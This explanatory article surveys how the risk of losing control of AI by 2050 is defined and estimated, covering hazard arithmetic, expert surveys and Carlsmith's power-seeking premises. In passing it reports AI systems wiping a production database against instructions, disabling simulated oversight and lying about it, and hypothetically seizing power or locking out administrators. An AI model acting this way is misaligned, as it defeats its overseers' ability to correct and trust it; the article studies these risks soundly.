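# Projecting the risk of losing control of AI to 2050

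## What a projection to mid-century claims

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear path to regaining it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about some version of this when computers were new. More recently, forecasting panels, risk modellers and individual researchers have estimated its probability, often in a form such as "a 10% chance by 2050". These estimates are projections. The event has no precedent, so forecasters can't calculate its probability from past frequency. They have to define the event, choose a date, and assume how AI and the measures against its dangers will develop until then. Two forecasters who both give a 10% chance can therefore have very different views of the future.

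### Loss of control and its degrees

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of the science for policymakers, prepared with help from over 100 experts. It uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For this to happen, the systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed them where they have the access and opportunity. Unlike a customer-service chatbot, for example, an AI agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself to new machines.

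Bengio and colleagues confine that account to active loss of control, in which a system works against oversight, for instance by disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand over more and more decisions to AI, without any system resisting them, until they no longer exercise meaningful oversight. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) reviewed the competing conceptions in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* and found that researchers also differ on speed. Some picture a quick and overt takeover, while others picture weaknesses accumulating over years. Unlike a quick takeover, a gradual loss of control may have no date, so a forecaster who includes it has to say what would count as losing control by the end of 2050.

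"Extremely costly or impossible" still covers a wide range. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A Deviation does limited harm and people can stop it easily, as when a coding assistant wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people can eventually contain it. Strict loss of control is maximal and permanent, with human extinction as the main example. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, based on a 2011 US government threshold for cyberattacks of national significance, adjusted for inflation.

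The researchers derived these grades from a search of 130 works. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and the researchers could estimate the cost of the outcome for 12 of them. Eight of these were Bounded and four were Strict. None fell below the $1.4 billion line, which is why the researchers don't count Deviations as loss of control. Twelve scenarios is a small sample, and the researchers used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish a severe but brief event from a milder, lasting one. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain. This leaves a gap for anyone making a projection, because a forecast of lost control might be meant to cover a world in which most people are alive but nobody can overrule the machines.

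The wording of a definition can settle the probability. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that a literal reader could say this has already happened, for example with the wiped database, which would make the probability by 2050 100%. They doubt that the drafters meant it so broadly, because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, with a significant effect on the EU market.

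### Events that forecasts often run together

Loss of control concerns who directs events, whereas the main forecasting surveys define an AI-related catastrophe by the number of deaths. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, experienced forecasters and the public, defined it as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within five years, which is over 800 million people at today's population. Extinction leaves nobody alive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses the power to steer its own future, whether or not people survive.

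Any of these can occur without some of the others. In one of the Bounded scenarios that Stix and colleagues collected, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports nearly stop working, and recovery is slow even after people take the systems offline. This is a loss of control, but the death toll would be far below 800 million. Conversely, a group that used a perfectly obedient AI to design a pandemic could cause a catastrophe, or conceivably extinction, without humans losing control of the AI.

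The probability in a projection depends on which event is being projected. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines takeover as misaligned AIs, systems acting egregiously against their developers' intentions, seizing effectively all power. It estimates that a takeover would have around a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people in expectation. It assumes that AIs with total power and no motive to spare people would end up killing everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But keeping people alive would take very little of their resources, so even a slight motive might be enough, and the paper puts the chance of some such motive at perhaps 85%. On these figures, a 10% chance of takeover corresponds to a 2.5% chance of extinction through takeover.

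Even 2.5% is too high as a figure for extinction by 2050, because the notes count any extinction within 300 years of the takeover. A takeover in 2045 that led to extinction in 2200 would be included. The conversion factor is also disputed. One commenter accepted the flow of the argument but put the chance that AIs would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%. If the rest of the reasoning holds, extinction would then follow takeover in at least 85% of cases. The notes are also labelled as speculative and low-effort.

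In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) reached a similar ordering using a different method, in an exercise he too calls rough. He compared advanced AI with sets of events that an AI takeover might plausibly resemble. He found that the expected degree of AI control over the world far exceeded the odds of human extinction, and he expected existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, to fall between the two.

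Surveys also define "catastrophe" differently. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, defines a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. The study's threshold for deaths is about 800 times lower than that of a forecast about the death of a tenth of humanity, and financial losses alone can meet its definition, so comparing the two directly would overstate the experts' pessimism.

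### Cumulative, yearly and conditional probabilities

A projection "by 2050" is a cumulative probability, the chance that the event happens at any time between now and 2050. Suppose a forecaster gives 3% by the end of 2030 and 8% by the end of 2050. The five-point difference is the chance that the event first happens in the twenty years between those dates. A cumulative probability can't fall as the target date moves later, so anyone who gives a lower figure for 2050 than for 2030 has made a mistake.

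The hazard rate is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In the same example the world has a 97% chance of reaching 2031 without the event. For a world that has got that far, the chance over the next twenty years is 5/97, or 5.2%, which comes to a hazard of about 0.26% a year if it is steady. To go from yearly hazards to a cumulative probability over T years, one uses

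P(T) = 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)),

where h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on. The chance of getting through one year without the event is exp(−h), which is close to 1 − h when h is small. Getting through all the years means multiplying these chances together, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Whatever probability remains is the chance that the event has occurred.

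A hazard of 0.5% in each of the 24 years from 2027 to 2050 adds up to 0.12, which the formula converts to a probability of 11.3%. The sum is close to that probability when the hazard is this low, but at 5% a year it reaches an impossible 120%, while the formula gives 70%.

The projected probability depends only on the sum of the yearly hazards, not on their timing. Six years at 2% each, with no danger afterwards, also add up to 0.12 and give 11.3% by 2050. If the target date moves to 2060, the steady hazard gives 15.6%, while the six-year hazard still gives 11.3%.

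A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median 5% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly to 2030, and 1% if it progresses slowly. An overall forecast also requires the probability of each condition. A reader who thinks rapid progress is 25% likely, and for simplicity treats every other case as slow, gets an overall probability of 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%.

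### The four choices behind a headline number

Every projection depends on the event and target date chosen, and on assumptions about how AI capabilities and safeguards (the technical and institutional measures meant to prevent loss of control or limit its harm) will develop. The statement "a 10% risk from AI by mid-century" gives a rough date but leaves out the event and the assumptions.

Redwood Research puts the chance that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction at no more than a quarter. If a forecast of 10% refers to takeover, the risk of extinction by that route is therefore at most 2.5%. If it refers to extinction, and the forecaster thinks only takeover could cause it, the implied risk of takeover is at least 40%.

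Confusing end dates can also distort an estimate. At a constant hazard from 2027 onward, a 10% risk by the end of 2050 becomes about 28% by the end of 2100. Under the same assumption, a 10% risk "this century" corresponds to 3.4% by the end of 2050, so quoting it as a mid-century figure overstates the risk.

The capability path is easier to overlook, because a forecaster may firmly expect it and never state it. If the 10% applies only when progress is rapid, and the risk is 2% otherwise, then a 25% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a demanding definition of "rapid". In the scenario described in *Introducing LEAP*, by 2030 AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average expert on the panel gave this scenario a 23% chance.

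A projection also depends on what it assumes people will do about the danger. A forecaster may give 10% as a warning of the risk if safeguards stay as they are, or as an estimate that already allows for everything governments and companies will do in response. If the 10% is a warning, and stronger safeguards would halve the risk and have a 60% chance of arriving in time, the overall risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 5% = 7%. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before any event could kill a tenth of humanity, while the experts in *Prioritizing risks from AI* judged the risks under business as usual.

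### Why the middle of the century is a hard target

The measured trends in AI cover only a few years. Bengio and colleagues cite one in the task horizon, which is the length of task that AI agents can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled human. It had doubled on average every seven months since 2019. A projection to the end of 2050 would extend those seven years of data by 24 years. If the trend held throughout, the task horizon would double more than 40 more times, growing from half an hour of human work to over a hundred million years. Long before then, either the trend will have changed or the measure will have become less useful. Bengio and colleagues look ahead only to 2030, and even over that period they find it plausible that progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

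Forecasters also disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Some expect it in the early 2030s, others only around the middle of the century or later. Suppose two people agree that such systems would bring a hazard of 1% a year from the day they arrive, and none before. If the first person expects them at the start of 2033, that leaves 18 years until the end of 2050, and the cumulative probability is 16%. If the second expects them at the start of 2049, it is 2%. The second person's estimate is lower because most of the risk they expect falls after 2050, and more so if, as Stix and colleagues argue, the vulnerability would last once it had appeared.

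### The missing link from present evidence to future risk

More data on today's AI systems would help less than one might hope, because there is no established way to convert it into a probability of losing control of later systems. In laboratory tests, for example, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. A forecaster can reasonably raise an estimate after seeing this, but how much to raise it is a matter of judgement.

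Bengio and colleagues write that the field lacks detailed threat models, which would explain how a system could get from particular abilities to actual loss of control. It also lacks estimates of the uncertainty about how the relevant capabilities and propensities will develop. It is difficult to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before mitigation should be mandatory. Even with an agreed threshold, evaluators would struggle to tell when a model had crossed it, since capabilities may interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand well. Bengio and colleagues judged overall in February 2026 that the evidence had grown but remained insufficient to determine reliably whether, and how, present capabilities and propensities would scale into loss of control.

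Five months later, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) described behaviour that undermines control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. It listed defining clear, usable red lines for such behaviour as research still to be done.

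## Asking experts and forecasters for the probability by 2050

Most published figures come from asking people, because no accepted method turns today's evidence into a probability. Elicitation means collecting people's probabilities by a set procedure. The organisers choose whom to ask, how to word the event, whether to attach a condition, and how to combine the answers into one number. Some ask only once, while others let respondents revise their answers, as the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did over three rounds. Recent results range from well under 1% to about 50%, and the organisers' choices account for part of that range.

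### Wording and conditions

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 and randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of its main question, which are listed in its *FAQ* on the survey. In the general version, respondents give the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version restricts the cause to human inability to control future advanced AI systems, and the third restricts the outcome to the next 100 years. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for the version about control.

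These answers are inconsistent because losing control is only one of the ways AI could bring about the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. A likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

Small details can also decide whether an event counts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models.

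A forecast that depends on a condition is harder to use, because the reader also has to know how likely the condition is. Organisers asked experts on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the scenario of rapid AI progress best matched reality. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to choose it. That figure is not quite a probability of rapid progress, because a forecaster could expect that split and still be certain that most members would choose a slower scenario. The institute reworded its report after critics pointed this out.

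### Combining the answers

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. For simplicity, we can suppose that each group has 11 members who all give their group's figure.

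The arithmetic mean is 10.1%. The geometric mean of odds is much lower. To calculate it, one converts each probability p to odds, multiplies the odds of all n forecasters, takes the nth root, and converts back:

o = p / (1 − p), O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), P = O / (1 + O).

A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and 0.12% to odds of about 0.0012. With equal groups, the pooled odds are √(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%.

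The median is the middle answer. With two equal groups, it is by convention the midpoint of the gap between them, 10.1%. But if one sceptic drops out, the median rises to 20%, and if one concerned member drops out instead, it falls to 0.12%. Either departure would move the arithmetic mean by only about half a percentage point.

The best way to combine forecasts depends on how one interprets their disagreement. If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is the arithmetic mean. The highest answers dominate this mean, so a few careless answers of 90% can distort it. The geometric mean gives more weight to very low answers, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero. Careless answers at either extreme have little effect on the median, which is why survey organisers tend to report it.

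The choice of averaging method hardly matters when forecasters roughly agree. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) combined six forecasts of a deadly natural pandemic, ranging from 10% to 30%, using a geometric mean of probabilities. The result was 22%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 23% and a median of 24.5%. The choice matters a great deal when answers differ by orders of magnitude. Freitas-Groff compared AI with humans as a newly superintelligent species and pooled estimates of the share of resources such a species comes to control. The weighted arithmetic mean was 5.99%, while the weighted geometric mean was 0.0141%, about 400 times lower.

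### The 2026 panel

The latest of these panel forecasts to 2050 come from Wave 9 of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. LEAP repeatedly surveys AI experts, about 60 superforecasters (generalists whose past forecasts have been highly accurate) and about 1,400 members of the public.

The main question was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If AI progresses slowly to 2030, the median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute calls this a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure rises more than twelvefold. By comparison, experts expected rapid progress to raise the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 by only about half.

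Both conditions describe AI progress only up to 2030. A forecaster who expects it to be slow until then and fast afterwards would include the later danger in the "slow" figure. The gap between 1% and 5% therefore measures the effect of progress before 2030, and the 1% isn't an estimate of the risk if AI never becomes very capable.

The institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the probability of one by 2100 at 15%. The institute calculated AI's share of this total risk for each respondent, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others considered the dangers that don't involve AI substantial.

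Forecasters think a smaller disaster is much more likely. The institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. For experts, this implies roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower.

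The institute's published highlights give medians but not the spread of answers. A median of 5% could come from experts who mostly answer between 3% and 8%, or from a panel in which half answer close to 0% and many answer 30%.

### The 2022 tournament

Four years earlier the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that 169 people took part, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. They made forecasts on their own, discussed them in teams and revised them between June and October 2022, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

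The organisers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. People who do well at reciprocal scoring tend to be more accurate over short periods, but it is unclear whether that extends to decades. Reciprocal scoring may also encourage people to give the answer they expect from others rather than their own.

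The median domain expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 0.73%. For extinction by 2050, the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a proportionally wider gap. In a later question, superforecasters raised their forecast of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when asked to assume that AI with human-level or transformative abilities arrived by 2070. Much of their disagreement with the experts may therefore have been about when such AI would arrive.

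Some participants complained of low effort and incoherent answers, such as giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. One superforecaster thought the group should have spent most of its time on a few central disagreements about AI instead of dividing it among 59 questions.

### Researchers' surveys and public statements

AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. The question has no target date, so an answer of 10% could refer mostly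 to the years after 2050.

In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who lead work on existential risks, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with half of them answering between 14% and 50%. In a comment on the results, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%.

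Other researchers gave figures in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* The newspaper summarized this as "this decade", which readers could take to mean before 2030. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

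In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a probability of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

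| Respondents | Event | Target date | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | Median 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Median 1% / 5% / 10% |
| LEAP experts / superforecasters / public, 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | Median 62% / 70% / 35% |
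| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI-related catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | None | Median 0.35% / 5% / 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | None | Median 0.01% / 0.73% / 2.13% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | None | Median 0.02% / 1.1% / 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | None | Median 0.0001% / 0.03% / 0.38% |
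| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment through inability to control AI | None | None | Median 10% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | None | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | None | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years | None | About 35% |
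| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction caused by AI | Ten years | None | Over 10% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Nanda, September 2026 | Extinction caused by AI | None | None | At least 10% |
| Irving, September 2026 | Extinction | None | None | About 50% |
| Williams, September 2026 | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

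The median LEAP expert gives a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity will die by 2050, even if AI progress is rapid. Hubinger gives more than twice that probability to everyone dying, in less than half the time, so their views are further apart than the difference in percentages.

### Which figures measure loss of control

None of the panels in the table asked for the probability of losing control of AI by 2050. LEAP and the tournament counted deaths, whether or not people had lost control. The adversarial collaboration asked about extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either a tiny world economy or fewer than a million people. One critic objected that this definition excludes a takeover in which AI systems run a booming economy and keep some humans alive.

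Among the surveys, AI Impacts' question about inability to control AI comes closest to asking for this probability, but it has no date and covers only losses of control that end in extinction or something similar. The summit attendees gave a date and included disempowerment, but they interpreted that word in different ways. One would not have counted a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility.

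Among the individuals, Shlegeris gave a number for takeover itself. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, described the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" only as "meaningful", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Much of what researchers fear from AI is misuse. The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, and over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. But Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% chose malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power and economic upheaval. Both ranked above AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

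A forecast of catastrophe includes catastrophes that happen under human control and leaves out losses of control that kill fewer people. The 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 that LEAP experts gave for rapid progress is therefore compatible with different chances of losing control. If loss of control causes a fifth of those catastrophes, and 90% of losses of control are that deadly, the chance of losing control is 0.2 × 5% / 0.9 = 1.1%. If it causes four fifths of them, and only a quarter of losses of control are that deadly, the chance is 0.8 × 5% / 0.25 = 16%.

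### Who answers

People who choose to spend time on AI risk tend to think it is high. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly reworded version of AI Impacts' general question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers attribute part of the difference to the self-selected audience, but the new wording and the more than two years between the surveys may also have contributed.

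Selection also affects the statements of insiders. The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed Irving and Nanda as part of a series. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, and that those who agreed mostly had something to say. The tournament's expert group was also unusual, since 42% of its members had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major risk. The figure for superforecasters was 9%.

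Concerned researchers may be more likely to respond to the AI Impacts surveys. In a discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano considered what would happen if they were three times as likely to respond. The share of all researchers giving a probability of at least 10% would then be about 20%, instead of the 40% the survey found. In the later survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Under the same assumption, if x is the true share, then 3x / (3x + 1 − x) = 0.51, so x is about 26% and the true median would be below 10%.

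AI Impacts replies that bias on this scale is unlikely. Its invitations do not mention risk, and about 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. They had little reason to join because of their views on AI risk, so this is good evidence that activists did not produce the 2023 median. It doesn't rule out other differences between the researchers who took part and the 85% who didn't, or show that people who have barely considered a question can estimate its answer. The organisers of the 2024 survey think researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, which may bias the results in the opposite direction.

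### Round numbers and tiny probabilities

Many of the medians are 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. Respondents seem to choose from a few convenient numbers, so the difference between 5% and 6% means little. They may also stay close to numbers they have already seen, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. One participant, who put the probability of human extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others treated a well-known estimate of 10% as the most pessimistic answer a sensible person could give.

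Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the training data rather than independent judgement. A forecaster who adds a language model's answer to a panel may therefore be counting the same human opinions twice.

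Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on the format of the question. In a test linked to the tournament, members of the public gave a median of 5% for extinction when they answered in percentages. When the organisers showed examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million. If experts are even a fraction as sensitive to the format, a figure such as 0.08% is very uncertain.

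AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its medians. A respondent who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would answer 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers also stood for tiny probabilities. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave about the same numbers as those who hadn't, or somewhat higher ones. These arguments are convincing for answers of 5% and above, but weaker for the lowest figures in the table, where a respondent would see little difference between 0.0001% and 0.01% even though the second is a hundred times the first.

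Some critics object to asking the question at all, arguing in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that framing it around extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before it mentioned extinction. It argues that policy always rests on guesses about the future, and that hearing the guesses of many informed people is better than leaving them unstated. It recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that need more careful analysis.

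### Medians that hide a split

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was 5%, but answers varied widely. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. Answers were similarly spread in the 2024 survey, where about half of the respondents gave less than 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. In the tournament, forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even after leaving out seven people who answered zero.

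Experts also disagree across a wider range of AI topics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts across all its questions. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

The median is the middle answer, so a few extreme answers can't move it far. But someone deciding how much to spend on safeguards also needs to know how many forecasters think the risk is high. Suppose 60 of 100 forecasters give 1% and 40 give 30%. The median is 1%, while the mean is 12.6%. Even the mean is too low if the 40 have evidence that the others lack, but it may be too high if they joined the panel because they were already worried.

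## Building the probability from steps and safeguards

Someone who gives a single number for loss of control has to weigh AI progress, commercial pressure, technical safety and the world's response all at once. The alternative is to split the event into parts, estimate each part, and combine the estimates. Readers can then see which part they disagree with and put in their own value. If the event requires A, B and C all to happen, its probability is

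P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the vertical bar means "given". The rule itself is always correct, but it is easy to put the wrong numbers into it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applied this rule to one route to disaster. AI systems that make plans have a reason to gain power, because power helps with almost any objective. If people build such systems with the wrong objectives, the systems might try to take power from them and resist being stopped. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely this is to cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. He divided the question into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

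He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or political strategy, make plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help them. He gave an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them, since many useful tasks seem to need planning. The other 20% mostly covers futures in which collections of specialised systems do the work instead.

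He put only a 40% probability on it being much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. Developers select systems by their behaviour and don't directly control their objectives, so he expected perfect alignment to be very hard. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system deceives its testers.

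If alignment is difficult in this sense, he thought there was a 65% chance that deployed systems would seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total. He expected smaller failures to come first, so damage on this scale would mean that people had not responded to them adequately. He then gave a 40% chance that the power-seeking would permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the world might still pull itself together at that point. Finally, he gave a 95% chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The product is

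0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%.

Carlsmith calls these numbers unstable. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The product is also a lower bound, because this kind of catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, people might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

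In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the report's premises. Expecting APS systems sooner can't explain the whole change, because the product would rise only to 7.9% even if they were certain to arrive by 2070. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later step or about the routes outside the premises.

Carlsmith's numbers also imply a 13.5% chance of power-seeking that does a trillion dollars of damage, and a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment. The chance of losing control probably lies between the two, since people could lose control of AI systems without nearly everyone being disempowered.

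### The same premises with superforecasters' numbers

Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the argument. They first worked alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and last updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares them with his own values and shows the product up to each step in brackets.

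| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% (65%) | 80% (80%) |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% (52%) | 90% (72%) |
| Alignment is much harder than attractive misalignment | 40% (21%) | 58% (42%) |
| Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% (14%) | 25% (10%) |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% (5.4%) | 5% (0.5%) |
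| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% (5.1%) | 40% (0.2%) |

The superforecasters thought it about twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would have strong reasons to build APS systems and would find them hard to align. Their overall risk estimate is lower because they gave the later steps a combined probability about 50 times lower than his. The main disagreement is therefore over whether people can contain misaligned systems after deploying them.

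The last premise depends partly on values, because someone could expect AI systems to disempower humanity and still doubt that this would destroy the value of the future. Carlsmith gives this as a reason not to defer to the superforecasters on that premise. A projection of loss of control should leave the premise out.

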